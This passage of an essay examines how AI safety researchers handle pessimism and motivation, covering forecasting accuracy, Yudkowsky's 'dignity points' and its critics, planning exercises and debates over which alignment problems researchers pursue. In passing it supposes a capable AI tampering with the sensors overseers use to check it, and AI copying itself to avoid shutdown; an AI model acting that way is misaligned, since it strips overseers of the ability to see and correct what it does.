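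Financial forecasts provide some evidence that gloomy people are more accurate. The Irish Times' *Depressed analysts make better earnings forecasts* describes a study that combined Gallup polling on depression with company earnings forecasts from Estimize, a website where anyone can post one. When depression levels were higher, pessimistic forecasts were more accurate than optimistic ones. *The Up Side of Being Down*, which also uses Estimize data, suggests that mild, persistent depression may restrain people's usual optimism. But if the polls measured the public's mood rather than that of individual forecasters, the pessimistic forecasters may not have been the depressed ones.

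Even if gloomy people were more accurate, the result would apply to AI only if people usually underestimate AI risk, as investors overrate companies. Investors find out every quarter whether they were too hopeful, but safety workers don't know whether people's usual estimate of extinction risk is too low or too high, so they can't tell whether gloom would correct it.

### Arguments about temperament

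Sceptics sometimes say that people who fear AI are gloomy by nature and would predict some other disaster if AI did not exist. Tyler Cowen's criticism, on his blog in March 2023, was more about habits of argument than character. He wrote that people who discuss the distant future in the abstract tend to talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to imagine everything being destroyed than how it might all hold together.

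In a LessWrong discussion of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, one reader asked why Cowen did not address the basic arguments for doom. The same complaint can fairly be made about any purely psychological explanation. The analyst's mood doesn't weaken his argument for a 20 percent risk, and if the argument has a false premise, a critic can point it out without mentioning his mood.

Worried people can make the reverse accusation, that the unworried are protecting their comfort. Someone who has children, shares in an AI company or a career in building models has reason to prefer a low estimate. Either side could easily make such a charge. In a November 2023 column in Advisor Perspectives, for example, the columnist writes that nobody can scientifically measure whether AI raises or lowers total risk, but chooses "a world with more intelligence and science rather than less". An opponent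 could attribute that choice to a cheerful temperament. The column's main objection to asking for a p(doom) is that such risks are very hard to estimate in the abstract, which would count against a confident 1 percent as much as a confident 50 percent.

A person's temperament affects how much others should learn from her opinion alone. Suppose 80 percent of gloomy people and 40 percent of cheerful people would be alarmed if AI risk were high, compared with 60 percent of gloomy people and 20 percent of cheerful people if it were low. The table shows the probability that the risk is high given one person's opinion, calculated with Bayes' rule from a starting probability of 20 percent.

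| Person | Chance the risk is high if she is alarmed | Chance the risk is high if she is calm |
|---|---|---|
| Gloomy | 25% | 11% |
| Cheerful | 33% | 16% |

A gloomy person's alarm is weaker evidence of danger than a cheerful person's, but it still raises the probability of danger. Because she is so often alarmed, her calm is stronger evidence of safety than a cheerful person's calm. Applying this to real people would require knowing how often each kind of person is alarmed in a safe world and in a dangerous one, and nobody has those figures.

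It is also unclear how gloomy safety workers are. Very few of the people in Greenberg's survey seemed to have a clinical disorder, although a person can have a gloomy temperament without one. Defensive pessimists may also sound gloomier than their estimates are. A critic who suspects that gloom is driving someone's p(doom) could check that person's predictions about unrelated matters, such as elections or their own health. If those are no darker than other people's and turn out about right, general gloominess is a poor explanation for the person's view of AI.

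### What scored forecasts can tell

Scores from past predictions are better evidence of accuracy than personality is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. By mid-2025 the Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, so it could compare the two groups' short-term predictions.

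The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 169 participants, found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The more worried group therefore had no general advantage. The questions ranged from bioweapons and nuclear weapons to renewable energy and AI benchmarks, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

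Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. They gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached it in July 2025. A common way to score a forecast of an event that happened is to square the difference between the forecast probability and 1, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. The superforecasters' median scores 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. In 2026 the Institute said benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating AI progress.

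The group that worried less about AI was also more wrong about how fast it would improve. That is some reason to distrust reassurance based on slow progress, but it is poor evidence for gloom. The groups differed in expertise as well as worry, and one unexpected advance in training could have caused several of their errors, so the AI questions are not fully independent tests. An enthusiast who expected AI to improve quickly and cure diseases would also have beaten both groups on the Olympiad question.

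Predicting what AI can do is also different from predicting whether it will cause a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that extremely capable AI will arrive by 2050 and a 2 percent chance that it will cause extinction if it arrives. Her overall estimate of extinction from such AI is 0.8 percent. If she raises the 40 percent to 90 because of fast progress, her overall estimate rises only to 1.8 percent. A colleague who agrees on the 90 percent but puts the chance of extinction after arrival at 20 percent has an overall estimate of 18 percent. Nearly all of their disagreement is about what happens after the AI arrives, which a mathematics benchmark doesn't test.

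Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, so it could also raise the 2 percent. Some sceptics have said they would worry more if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Predictions about such dangerous abilities are a fairer test of the two sides than predictions about mathematics, provided both sides agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens would tell us little about whose forecast was more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 1 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent. If humanity survives, the first will have given that outcome 99 percent and the second 90 percent. The ratio is only 1.1, so survival would barely favour the first forecaster over the second.

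The researcher can learn more about her bias by scoring predictions about her experiments. If she gives 40 unrelated experiments a 30 percent chance each, about 12 should work, and chance alone will usually keep the number between 6 and 18. If 20 work, she has probably been too gloomy, and if only 4 do, too hopeful. She would need to write down each estimate before seeing the result, because a good week could easily change her memory of how confident she was. The record would help her judge the next experiment but not correct her p(doom), since a person can be too hopeful about her own work and too gloomy about everyone else's.

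## Can effort be sustained without changing the estimate?

A record of scored predictions can keep the researcher honest about her estimate, but it won't motivate her to work when her morale is low. If something else could, she could leave the estimate at 30 percent. Her argument for a licence was that anybody who believed 30 percent would quit, and it fails if people can believe that figure and keep working.

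*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a summary of Yudkowsky's 2022 post, describes a trap that can catch very pessimistic people. They care about humanity's survival but think nothing they do has a decent chance of securing it, so they do nothing, even though some actions would help more than others. They could escape by changing their beliefs, which means adopting a motivated estimate. They could also change their psychology so that low odds stop discouraging them, which would be ideal but has rarely worked, or they could change their goal. Other writers would keep the goal and change how a person feels, which bets she thinks are worth making, or what she assumes when she acts.

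### Dignity points

Yudkowsky proposed changing the goal from survival to dignity, which he measures in log odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 1 percent to 2 percent raises the odds from 1/99 to 2/98, a factor of 2.02, and so adds about 1.01 bits.

| Change in the chance of survival | Odds multiply by | Dignity earned |
|---|---|---|
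| 1% to 2% | 2.02 | 1.01 bits |
| 10% to 11% | 1.11 | 0.15 bits |
| 50% to 51% | 1.04 | 0.06 bits |
| 80% to 81% | 1.07 | 0.09 bits |
| 98% to 99% | 2.02 | 1.01 bits |

Every row adds one percentage point to the chance of survival, so each saves the same number of lives on average, but a person earns nearly 18 times as much dignity for adding that point at 1 percent as at 50 percent. This is meant to encourage people who think the chance is tiny. Survival is all or nothing, so someone who expects the worst can never feel partly successful by that measure, but she can still earn a bit of dignity, or half a bit, in a world that is probably doomed.

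*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains why Yudkowsky would rather change the goal than the belief. He had argued earlier that false beliefs lead to other false beliefs, and a new goal avoids this. But a new goal can still lead to worse decisions if it ranks plans differently from the old one. When the effects of two plans are certain, raising the log odds of survival ranks them the same way as raising the chance of survival, because a higher chance always means higher log odds.

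Scoring plans in bits of log-odds can favor the wrong one when a plan is a gamble. Suppose the chance of survival is 2 percent. A cautious plan would raise it to 4 percent, and a risky plan has an even chance of raising it to 10 percent or lowering it to 1. The risky plan is better for survival because it gives an average chance of 5.5 percent. But if a worker scores each possible result separately and averages the scores, the cautious plan scores 1.03 bits and the risky one averages 0.72, so she chooses the cautious plan. Above 50 percent, the scores instead make some gambles look better than they are.

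She can avoid both errors by averaging the chances and then converting the average to log odds. This gives the risky plan 1.51 bits, and the scores agree with the probabilities. The points are safe to use when they don't affect which plan she picks and only make a small improvement feel worth the trouble.

The points also give people a new motive to be pessimistic. A worker who thinks her project adds one percentage point to humanity's chance of survival would earn far more dignity for it if she believed the starting chance was 1 percent instead of 50. This temptation disappears if she thinks of her effect as a multiple of the odds, because doubling them earns one bit whatever the starting odds. Thinking that way also helps people who disagree about the danger compare how much a project helps. One reader gave the example of two people trying to open a combination lock in the dark. If they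 learn the first digit, they can agree that a guess is now ten times as likely to open it, even if one thinks the lock has three dials and the other thinks it has ten.

A worker can't use the points to decide how much of her life to give to the problem, though. Each doubling of the odds earns the same amount of dignity, but doubling them from 50 percent raises the chance of survival by almost 17 percentage points, while doubling them from 1 percent raises it by only one. Yudkowsky's own efforts followed the percentages. He wrote that he fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed about 50 percent likely. By 2022 he thought it far less likely and was trying a little less hard, which he described as being kind to himself.

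### Turner's vault and Ladish's cards

The AI researcher Alex Turner replied to Yudkowsky within weeks in "Emotionally Confronting a Probably-Doomed World: Against Motivation Via Dignity Points". He imagined his mother locked in a vault that stood for the planet, with his father and brother inside too. To save her, he would look for "plans which get my mother out of the damn vault", and he thought this was different from looking for dignified plans.

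He has a point about the word "dignity", because Yudkowsky uses it in two ways. In one, dignity is measured by how much an action improves humanity's log odds of survival, so a warning that changes nothing adds none. But Yudkowsky also writes that it would be more dignified for humanity to die after somebody had heroically warned the managers of an AI project and they had gone ahead anyway. A policy analyst thinking of dignity in this second sense might make a brave speech to a committee that had already decided, instead of spending the week getting one clause into a bill.

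In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), Ruby, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, responds to Turner's essay that the two searches differ only for people who are bad at making dignified plans. When his wife had cancer, he did many things because he didn't want to think later of something he had left undone. She recovered. Fear of regret can evidently lead a person to look for treatments that work, but it can also lead him to look for treatments that will let him say he tried everything, which may not be the same ones.

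Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, accepted Yudkowsky's strategy and objected only to the mindset. To him, "dying with dignity" suggests a terminally ill patient who is peaceful and has stopped fighting. He prefers the image of a losing card player who plays to her outs, and in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* he adds that someone with no outs should look for some. He also motivates himself by imagining a glorious future. Oettingen and Mayer's studies are evidence against that part of his advice, since participants who had more pleasant fantasies about success tended to do worse.

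Readers worried about what Ladish's phrase would encourage, and one imagined a hundred people, each playing to different outs, working at cross-purposes. *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* raises the related problem that a person looking for a complete route to victory might pass over work that would help under many plans, such as better tools for seeing inside AI models. A card player needs such a route, for example a 10 percent draw followed by a 30 percent one, but a safety worker can make things better without one.

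Ruby also doubts that many people can be motivated by an outcome they think very unlikely. He suspects that those who seem to be have quietly adopted the goal of playing their outs as well as possible, which he regards as the same as pursuing dignity points. If he is right, Turner and Ladish differ from Yudkowsky less than they think. All three want people to know the odds and keep looking for ways to improve them, but they disagree about which way of framing the goal makes that bearable.

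People usually settle this disagreement by letting everyone use the framing that suits them. Ladish said he was very confident that Yudkowsky's phrase was counterproductive for him, and much less sure that his own phrase would work for people in general. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* goes further and claims that people who find the dignity mindset harmful won't use it. That is too optimistic, because people don't choose everything they hear. A leading alignment researcher told Ladish that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. The head of a team also has to address everyone at once, and any phrase she picks will suit some of them badly.

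A person may also be wrong about what suits her. In Tenney and colleagues' experiments, people greatly overestimated how much optimism would improve performance. A safety worker could do a little better than guessing if she kept one picture in mind for two weeks and another for the next two, then counted the experiments she finished in each period.

There is good evidence from outside AI safety that goals affect effort. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed 35 years of research in 2002 and reported that people with specific, difficult goals usually outperform people told only to do their best. But goals work better with feedback on progress, and nobody can tell a safety worker how many bits of dignity she has earned. On this evidence, "run three tests of the detector by Friday" is a better goal than either survival or dignity, though it would do little for someone who thinks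 the detector is useless.

### Separating mood from the odds

Nate Soares, who defended walled-off false beliefs in 2014, later gave advice that requires no false beliefs. In "Detach the grim-o-meter", he writes that many people seem to have an internal gauge of how grim things are and feel obliged to set it by the state of the world. He thinks this is hopeless because the gauge has perhaps seven to twelve settings and the world has billions of people. Anyone who tried to match the gauge to the world would feel as grim as possible for the rest of their life.

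Soares advises readers to become grimmer when a task is hard and they need to concentrate, and to let the grimness go when they can rest. A person can face something terrible, become more determined, and then enjoy an afternoon picnic. On this advice, the analyst leaves his p(doom) at 20 percent but stops treating it as a guide to how he should feel when he isn't working. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* similarly treats gloom as useful when it is about something a person can affect, and compares worrying about anything else to worrying about money that is already gone.

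Keeping the estimate separate from feeling could backfire for someone who acts only on dangers that feel real. The writer who felt the danger only after the attack on Hugging Face had, in effect, already separated the two, and needed to feel the danger as well as believe in it.

Ruby himself gives the opposite advice. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), he compares his outlook to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone he loves has the illness, including a daughter born the year before. He puts the chance that things go well at perhaps 3 or 5 percent. He won't seek relief by adopting a happier belief or by distracting himself from the one he has. He advises readers to let the painful feeling stay, notice the gap between having it and reacting to it, and go on collecting whatever is good in life. In his experience, struggling against the feeling makes it worse, and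 when he stops, it often fades into the background.

Ruby also describes two temptations to be too pessimistic. Settling on certain doom can relieve the discomfort of uncertainty, and a person who has given up all hope has less to lose from the next piece of bad news. He noticed that he could comfort himself with a high estimate of the danger, whereas the usual worry is that safety workers will comfort themselves with low ones. He says he tries to resist this.

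The *Slow Guide* and Soares's essay disagree about attention as well as feeling. Ruby thinks nearly everyone spends too little time looking at the danger, and he chooses to err on the side of looking too much. In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, he discusses an essayist called Sarah, who thinks people can work in the "Fast World", where AI may transform everything within a few years, but shouldn't live there. She can bear it for minutes or hours at a time. She admits that her ordinary life depends on a kind of denial, but defends that denial. Ruby accepts putting fear aside for an afternoon but objects to avoiding it altogether, which seems a workable distinction. A person can check which she is doing by asking whether she still opens discouraging emails when she returns to work.

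Yudkowsky is often asked how he copes. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he gives three answers, which he warns will probably help almost nobody. First, he writes fiction, and he regards going mad as the world ends as a tired plot that he would be embarrassed to write for himself. Second, he reminds himself that the end of the world is not about him, so his feelings about it don't deserve much of his attention. Third, he decides to stay sane. He thinks people do some foolish things mainly because they expected to, so he refuses to tell himself that he will, or naturally would, fall apart when the news gets worse.

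His methods are for controlling what a person does about her distress, and he says they do not stop the pain itself. A hot stove hurts to touch whatever a person expects, and he allows that suffering over AI may be equally direct. He also does not think clear thinking can replace medication for someone who needs it. Raymond Arnold, who asked him to write the piece, replied that he had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about AI and that hearing "have you considered just… not doing that?" had helped.

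One commenter described people whose sense of purpose depends on leaving a mark on a world that outlasts them. If they come to believe the world won't outlast them, they may be perfectly calm but not know what to do from day to day. Resolving to behave sensibly wouldn't help them, because they no longer know what sensible behaviour is. Someone in the thread suggested starting with "Stay still, die quietly" as a plan that beats going crazy, then replacing it with anything better. That plan might stop someone from doing harm, but it won't sustain a research career.

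Of these proposals, only Ruby's resembles something psychologists have tested. He says it is his own version of acceptance and commitment therapy and related treatments, which teach patients to make room for painful thoughts while doing what they value. In 2015, A-Tjak and colleagues combined 39 randomised trials of acceptance and commitment therapy and found that it worked better than a waiting list, a placebo treatment or usual care, but not significantly better than established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The trials show that people can improve without first being persuaded that what they fear is unlikely. But the patients had problems such as anxiety, addiction and chronic pain, and worked with a therapist, so the trials can't show that reading an essay helps a worried safety researcher.

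Acceptance has risks for people whose distress comes from something they could change. A tester who learns to accept her exhaustion may put off asking for another tester. Ruby's distinction helps, since he accepts the emotion but not the situation, though applying it at the end of a 60-hour week takes some self-knowledge. He also warns that someone who can think only of doom may have, along with a justified fear, a problem with anxiety or obsession, for which he suggests treatment.

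### Bets that will probably fail

Much of the discouragement comes from the thought that a project isn't worth doing if it will probably fail. A person can reject that thought without changing the estimate. Suppose the researcher's method, if it worked, would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, so a 30 percent chance of success would save 2,400. A 60 percent chance would save 4,800, and a 3 percent chance 240. She would have good reason to go to work at any of these odds.

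Julia Galef, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, argues in *The Scout Mindset* (2021) that people can stay motivated without overestimating their chances. She contrasts scouts, who want an accurate map, with soldiers, who defend a position, and disputes the popular advice that people must believe in their success to achieve it. Elon Musk gave his rocket company SpaceX about a 10 percent chance of success, and Jeff Bezos gave Amazon about 30 percent. Both thought the potential reward justified the risk. Galef argues that founders like these can cope with setbacks because they already considered failure a likely result, and that someone who makes many good bets over a lifetime can expect some to succeed.

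A commenter on *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that optimism is a duty, and explains it by saying that only optimists work to improve the world. If Galef reports their estimates correctly, Musk and Bezos are counterexamples, because they worked hard at low odds. They are weak evidence about everyone else, though, because both succeeded. Galef's book doesn't include equally realistic founders who saw a 10 percent chance and went back to their old jobs, or who kept going and lost everything. The two cases therefore don't show how many safety workers could sustain their effort at low odds.

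Galef also recommends planning for failure, because bad news is easier to face once a person knows what she would do about it. If the researcher worked out which parts of her code another team could use and whom she would ask for her next job, an estimate of 30 percent might frighten her less and so reduce her need to believe 60 percent.

Expected value does not motivate everyone, because people often respond to proportions. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues, people valued aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp more when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000. A one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk is a tiny proportion of a huge danger, so the researcher may agree that it is worth 2,400 lives but still feel that it is worthless. The same research suggests why Yudkowsky's points might motivate her, since going from 1 percent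 to 2 percent is a doubling.

The calculation also does little to stop procrastination. If someone has the present bias in Bénabou and Tirole's model, showing her again that the bet is good would confirm the plan she made on Sunday but wouldn't get her to work on Monday. Galef's advice is for people who think low odds make the work pointless, and they may be a minority of those who can't get started.

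It can fail for a more practical reason. The benefit of a risky project goes to everyone, while much of the risk falls on the person doing it. A fellow with six months of funding has to show results before she applies for the next post. If her project has a 30 percent chance of working and she has time for only one, she has a 70 percent chance of going to interviews with a failed method. Her fear is rational, and thinking about the benefit to 8 billion people won't remove it. A funder could remove it by promising to judge her on how well she ran the tests.

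*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* argues that even if we are probably doomed, trying hard is worth about as much on average as saving a whole planet's civilisation, because humanity might have a vast future if it survives. It credits the idea to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With stakes that large, a project with a 0.003 percent chance of success is worth doing, and so is one with a 30 percent chance. This is comforting to people who were going to work on AI safety anyway, but it doesn't help them tell good projects from bad ones. To decide what to work on, they have to set the stakes aside and compare the projects' chances of success, so they need accurate estimates of those chances.

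### Acting on an assumption

On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of hope, the researcher can act as though her method will work while still believing it has a 30 percent chance. "Hope and Its Place in Mind" (2004) starts from the common view that to hope for something is to want it and think it possible. Pettit thinks this view doesn't explain how hope keeps people going. In the fuller sense he proposes, a hopeful person acts as if the outcome will happen, or at least has a good chance, however likely she believes it to be.

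Pettit compares hope with precaution. A careful builder budgets for higher costs than he expects because that is a safe assumption to plan by, and he doesn't deceive himself about the likely costs in doing so. A hopeful person adopts an optimistic assumption in the same way, to avoid losing heart. Evidence changes from week to week, and someone whose effort followed it would swing between enthusiasm and idleness. Pettit calls the ability to hold steady a kind of resolve.

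On this account, the researcher lowers her estimate from 40 to 30 percent after the two failed experiments, writes the new figure down, and keeps the same timetable. Morton and Paul would instead have her belief respond slowly to the bad news, which keeps her steady but makes her estimate somewhat less accurate. Pettit's version avoids that loss of accuracy, and the builder's example suggests that the analyst can use it too. He can draft emergency rules as though a catastrophe were coming and still tell anyone who asks that his estimate is 20 percent.

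Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, recommends something similar for planning. In *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’*, he writes that spectators start from the present and ask how likely success is, but participants should weigh options, starting from success and working backwards to what it would require. If success requires solving several problems, someone working on one may assume that people will solve the others, since her work won't matter if they don't. Drexler denies that this is optimism. Suppose that proving software secure has a 20 percent chance of becoming practical overall, but an 80 percent chance if people can safely steer advanced AI and use it to write the proofs. Someone designing for that world should use the 80 percent figure.

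Drexler relies heavily on the assumption that people will be able to steer superintelligent AI "or nothing else matters". That is reasonable for exploring what such AI could do, but it would mislead someone deciding which safety work to fund. If steering turns out to be impossible, a treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence could matter more than anything else, and a planner who never considers that possibility will see no value in such a treaty. Yudkowsky's objection to convenient assumptions applies here too.

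Pettit's proposal also needs a rule for stopping, because without one the researcher may go on for years knowing that her project is failing. If bad news never changes what she does, it hardly matters that she believes it. She could decide at the start to act as though the method will work until the end of June, or until her estimate falls below 15 percent, and then reconsider from scratch whether to continue.

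A more serious objection is that people who pretend something is true for long enough come to believe it. A 2024 study by David Vaidis and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Students at 39 laboratories wrote an essay supporting a policy they disliked, and afterwards they were more favourable to it than students who had written about something neutral. The study did not support the classic theory that people change their minds because they feel they chose to argue the other side, since students given little choice shifted about as much as those given more. Still, a single essay moved their attitudes, and a researcher may spend a year writing plans, grant reports and emails that assume her method works.

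Yudkowsky believes he can keep a plan separate from a prediction. To get out of bed, he pictures himself getting up in a few moments and lets the picture turn into movement. He says that the picture feels like a prediction, because the brain stores plans and expectations in much the same form, but that he treats it as a plan he is editing. He doesn't need to convince himself that he is more likely to get up than he was yesterday. He expects few readers to recognize this in their own minds. If people do confuse plans and predictions as easily as he thinks, most would be safer keeping the two separate on paper. A researcher can write the current estimate and its date, such as "30 percent, June 3", at the top of each plan that assumes success, and update it whenever the evidence changes.

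That protects her better than it protects her colleagues. A student who joins the project later hears everyone talk as if the method will work, and nobody thinks to tell him that they are only assuming this for planning. He may believe them, turn down another offer and repeat the claim to a funder.

The researcher may be able to get the same steadiness without assuming anything about success. In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of "if-then" plans, in which people decide in advance when and where they will act. They found that the plans helped people reach their goals (*d* = 0.65, a medium-to-large effect). The researcher could decide to open the log of the failed experiment once she has made her coffee on Monday. She can do that as easily if she puts the chance of success at 30 percent as if she puts it at 60. Most of the tests concerned goals that people already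 wanted to reach, such as exercising or taking their medicine, so the technique suits a researcher who intends to work but doesn't. It would help the Google DeepMind employee who thought that making AI safer was an impossible mission less.

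## What have motivated estimates done to research choices?

If motivated estimates do harm, some of the harm should show in which projects safety workers choose and which they give up. The evidence on this is thin. It consists of workshop exercises, a survey, a few people's accounts of themselves, and a larger number of accounts people give of one another. Nobody has given some workers hopeful estimates and others accurate ones and then followed what they worked on.

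Most of this evidence can't distinguish motive from honest error, since a researcher who overrates her project may simply have misjudged it. Motive is more likely if she rates the project lower after leaving it, or when she can win money for accuracy. It would also be more likely if people who had to carry out a plan rated it higher than equally informed observers did. A mistake in a convenient direction is weaker evidence of motive, because people also make such mistakes by accident.

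### Arnold's puzzle exercises

In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024), Raymond Arnold, who runs planning workshops, describes exercises based on *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules of each level by pushing words around. Players normally learn by moving things and seeing what happens, but Arnold's participants had to write a complete plan first, with a probability for each step, and then try to solve the level on the first attempt. When they didn't know how part of the level worked, they had to guess, and Arnold suggested making two or three guesses for each unknown.

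He began with three young alignment researchers, one at a time. Two were new to the game and got through the first couple of levels easily before meeting a harder one. The third had played a little and started near where he had left off. Each studied the level for a while and decided it looked impossible unless an assumption they had come up with was true. They didn't much believe the assumption, yet they put its chance of being true at 70 percent.

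The assumption was false and the plan failed. Each of them then chose a different assumption that they would normally have thought unlikely, also gave it about 70 percent, and failed again. The same thing happened on the third attempts, so all nine predictions were wrong. Only one person lowered his estimate, to 60 percent, on his second or third try.

If the stated odds had been accurate and the attempts independent, nine failures would happen about once in 38,000 times. The attempts were not fully independent, since a player who misunderstands a level may carry that misunderstanding into every plan. But even a single player who is right 70 percent of the time should fail three times in a row only 2.7 percent of the time, and all three players did. Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with other young people, who were up to 90 percent sure of plans that then failed.

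A later group included more experienced safety workers, several of them fairly pessimistic, and Arnold thinks it did better overall. One person solved the level at the first attempt. Another failed but had given a suitably low chance of success. A third, whom Arnold calls Bob, gave himself about a 50 percent chance on each of three attempts and apparently failed all three. A calibrated person would do that 12.5 percent of the time, so Bob's record is little evidence of overconfidence. But he was shaken because he had expected surprises and still didn't foresee where his errors would come from, and he left unsure whether he believed in long-term planning. The group was too small to show whether its better results came from pessimism, experience or luck.

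Arnold describes the first three players as slipping sideways into a more convenient world. Their 70 percent estimate was high enough to justify trying the plan but still left them an excuse if it failed. The estimate seems motivated, but part of their reasoning was sound. A designer had made sure the level had a solution, so if the only possible solution needed the assumption, the assumption had to be true.

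Suppose a player thinks her assumption has a 10 percent chance of being true, and that if it is false, there is a 5 percent chance she has overlooked some other solution. Given that the level is solvable, the chance that her assumption is true rises to 69 percent. If she had allowed a 30 percent chance of an overlooked solution, it would have risen to only 27 percent. She could therefore reach 70 percent just by overestimating how thoroughly she had searched.

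This explains the first attempt better than the others. By the second, each player had learned that the level had a solution they had missed, and they had learned this again by the third. Arnold could separate the two explanations by asking observers who didn't have to play to rate the same assumptions. If the observers said 25 percent and the players said 70, the likely cause would be the players' desire for a workable plan.

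The sound part of the players' argument doesn't apply to alignment research, because nobody has guaranteed that the alignment problem has a solution. "Otherwise it's impossible" therefore gives a researcher no reason to think her assumption is true.

Arnold infers that people who plan research over several years probably make the same mistake with less chance of finding out. He admits that puzzles are designed to be more counterintuitive than reality, so blaming people for falling into their traps is a little unfair. But a puzzle is also a small world in which the player knows which questions to ask and when she has finished. He thinks three groups should be scared: theorists who get almost no feedback, engineers whose feedback comes from current models and may not apply to superintelligent ones, and policy workers who can see some ways to intervene but not what those would affect. He has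 no proven remedy, but he is more hopeful about researchers who list their basic assumptions and have worked out what they would do if those were false. His players made only one convenient assumption at a time, while a plan for AI policy can easily depend on four.

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who works on AI safety, disagreed with people who concluded from such exercises that alignment researchers should practise solving complicated games in one go. He thought the obvious lesson was to avoid ever having to do so. Scientists avoid this by exploring, noticing regularities and building intuitions. Vaintrob also strongly disagreed with trying to write a plan for AI safety that covers the whole problem.

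Arnold agreed that real plans won't run from start to finish. He still wanted researchers to have a clear story of how their work fits into something that solves the hard parts, because people who never picture this tend to waste effort in predictable ways. Vaintrob answered that they largely agreed and that Arnold's post was not the main example of what Vaintrob was criticizing.

Vaintrob's advice would make inflated estimates less harmful but no less common. Someone who tries three false assumptions in a row, and assigns a 70 percent probability to each, loses three weeks if each takes a week to test and three years if each takes a year. The advice works only where tests are possible. Some assumptions about superintelligent AI may not be testable until someone builds it, when a failure could be irreversible.

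### Do researchers avoid the hardest problems?

Arnold noticed another error in himself that did not involve stated odds. On a physics problem, he tried several approaches, built estimates and felt he was making progress, but he got the wrong answer. His study partner got the right one with thought experiments. Arnold had put his effort into work that gave him a feeling of progress, which had little to do with whether he was getting closer to the answer.

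John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, claims that most safety researchers and activists work on easy problems instead of problems likely to decide whether humanity survives. His December 2024 post, *The Field of AI Alignment*, opens with the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park and looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth takes his claim as given, links to arguments for it elsewhere, and spends the post explaining how the situation came about.

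His main explanation does not depend on motivated estimates. In his example, Alice and Bob are new to the field. Alice studies how to get an AI model to reveal what it knows, and Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him.

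Selection of this kind could change a field quickly, even if everyone's estimates were accurate throughout. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second give up each year. After two years, 2 people are left on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones.

Wentworth's second explanation, which he calls flinching away, involves motive. Carol is working on Alice's problem when she realises that a capable AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that they never see what went wrong. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and within seconds turns back to something easier. She may justify this afterwards by adding a simplifying assumption and declaring the problem impossible without it, which Wentworth compares with what Arnold's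 players did, or by saying that near-term AIs will handle the hard part. Most often, he thinks, she never asks whether the easier work helps, because her friends act as if it does.

Carol would be tempted to inflate a different number from the one that the researcher with the deception detector wants to raise. She may know exactly how likely her easy project is to succeed, but she may overrate how much its success would be worth. Wentworth said in the discussion that the people he argues with seldom insist that their approach will solve alignment, but do insist that their research is valuable, perhaps as one part of a larger solution that nobody has yet described.

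Critics replied that an easier problem can be the right choice. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers rightly choosing problems they can make progress on. Suppose Carol has a 2 percent chance of solving a hard problem, which would be worth 100, and a 50 percent chance of succeeding at an easy project, which would be worth 10. The expected values are 2 and 5, so she should take the easy project. If its success would really be worth only 2, its expected value drops to 1 and she should take the hard problem. The dispute is therefore about what success on the easier problem would achieve, which nobody can measure yet.

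Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued from the history of AI that people are bad at judging which research will lead to progress. Experts in language and vision used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real understanding. In the replies collected under *The Field of AI Alignment*, he recalled that many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and that the key paper on how models improve with size went almost unnoticed when it came out. Gao thought interpretability might also look like a detour but turn out to lead to a solution. Wentworth partly agreed, saying interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as there seems to be.

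Another reply is that researchers have wasted as much effort by sticking with hard problems as by avoiding them. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, and several programmes that leading researchers were pursuing in 2018 have made little progress since. A researcher determined to face hard problems can spend years on the wrong one, and the confidence that keeps her there will also make it harder for her to switch.

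People disagree about whether the flinch happens. One commenter doubted it because researchers win respect for pointing out new difficulties. Another said that it certainly does, and that five years earlier people had openly said, in effect, that the real problems were too hard, that they had to eat and have friends, and that they would work on something else. Someone who says this openly has changed projects for practical reasons, without distorting her estimate. If the second commenter is right that people have since stopped saying it, either they have become less candid or they have come to believe that the easier work matters.

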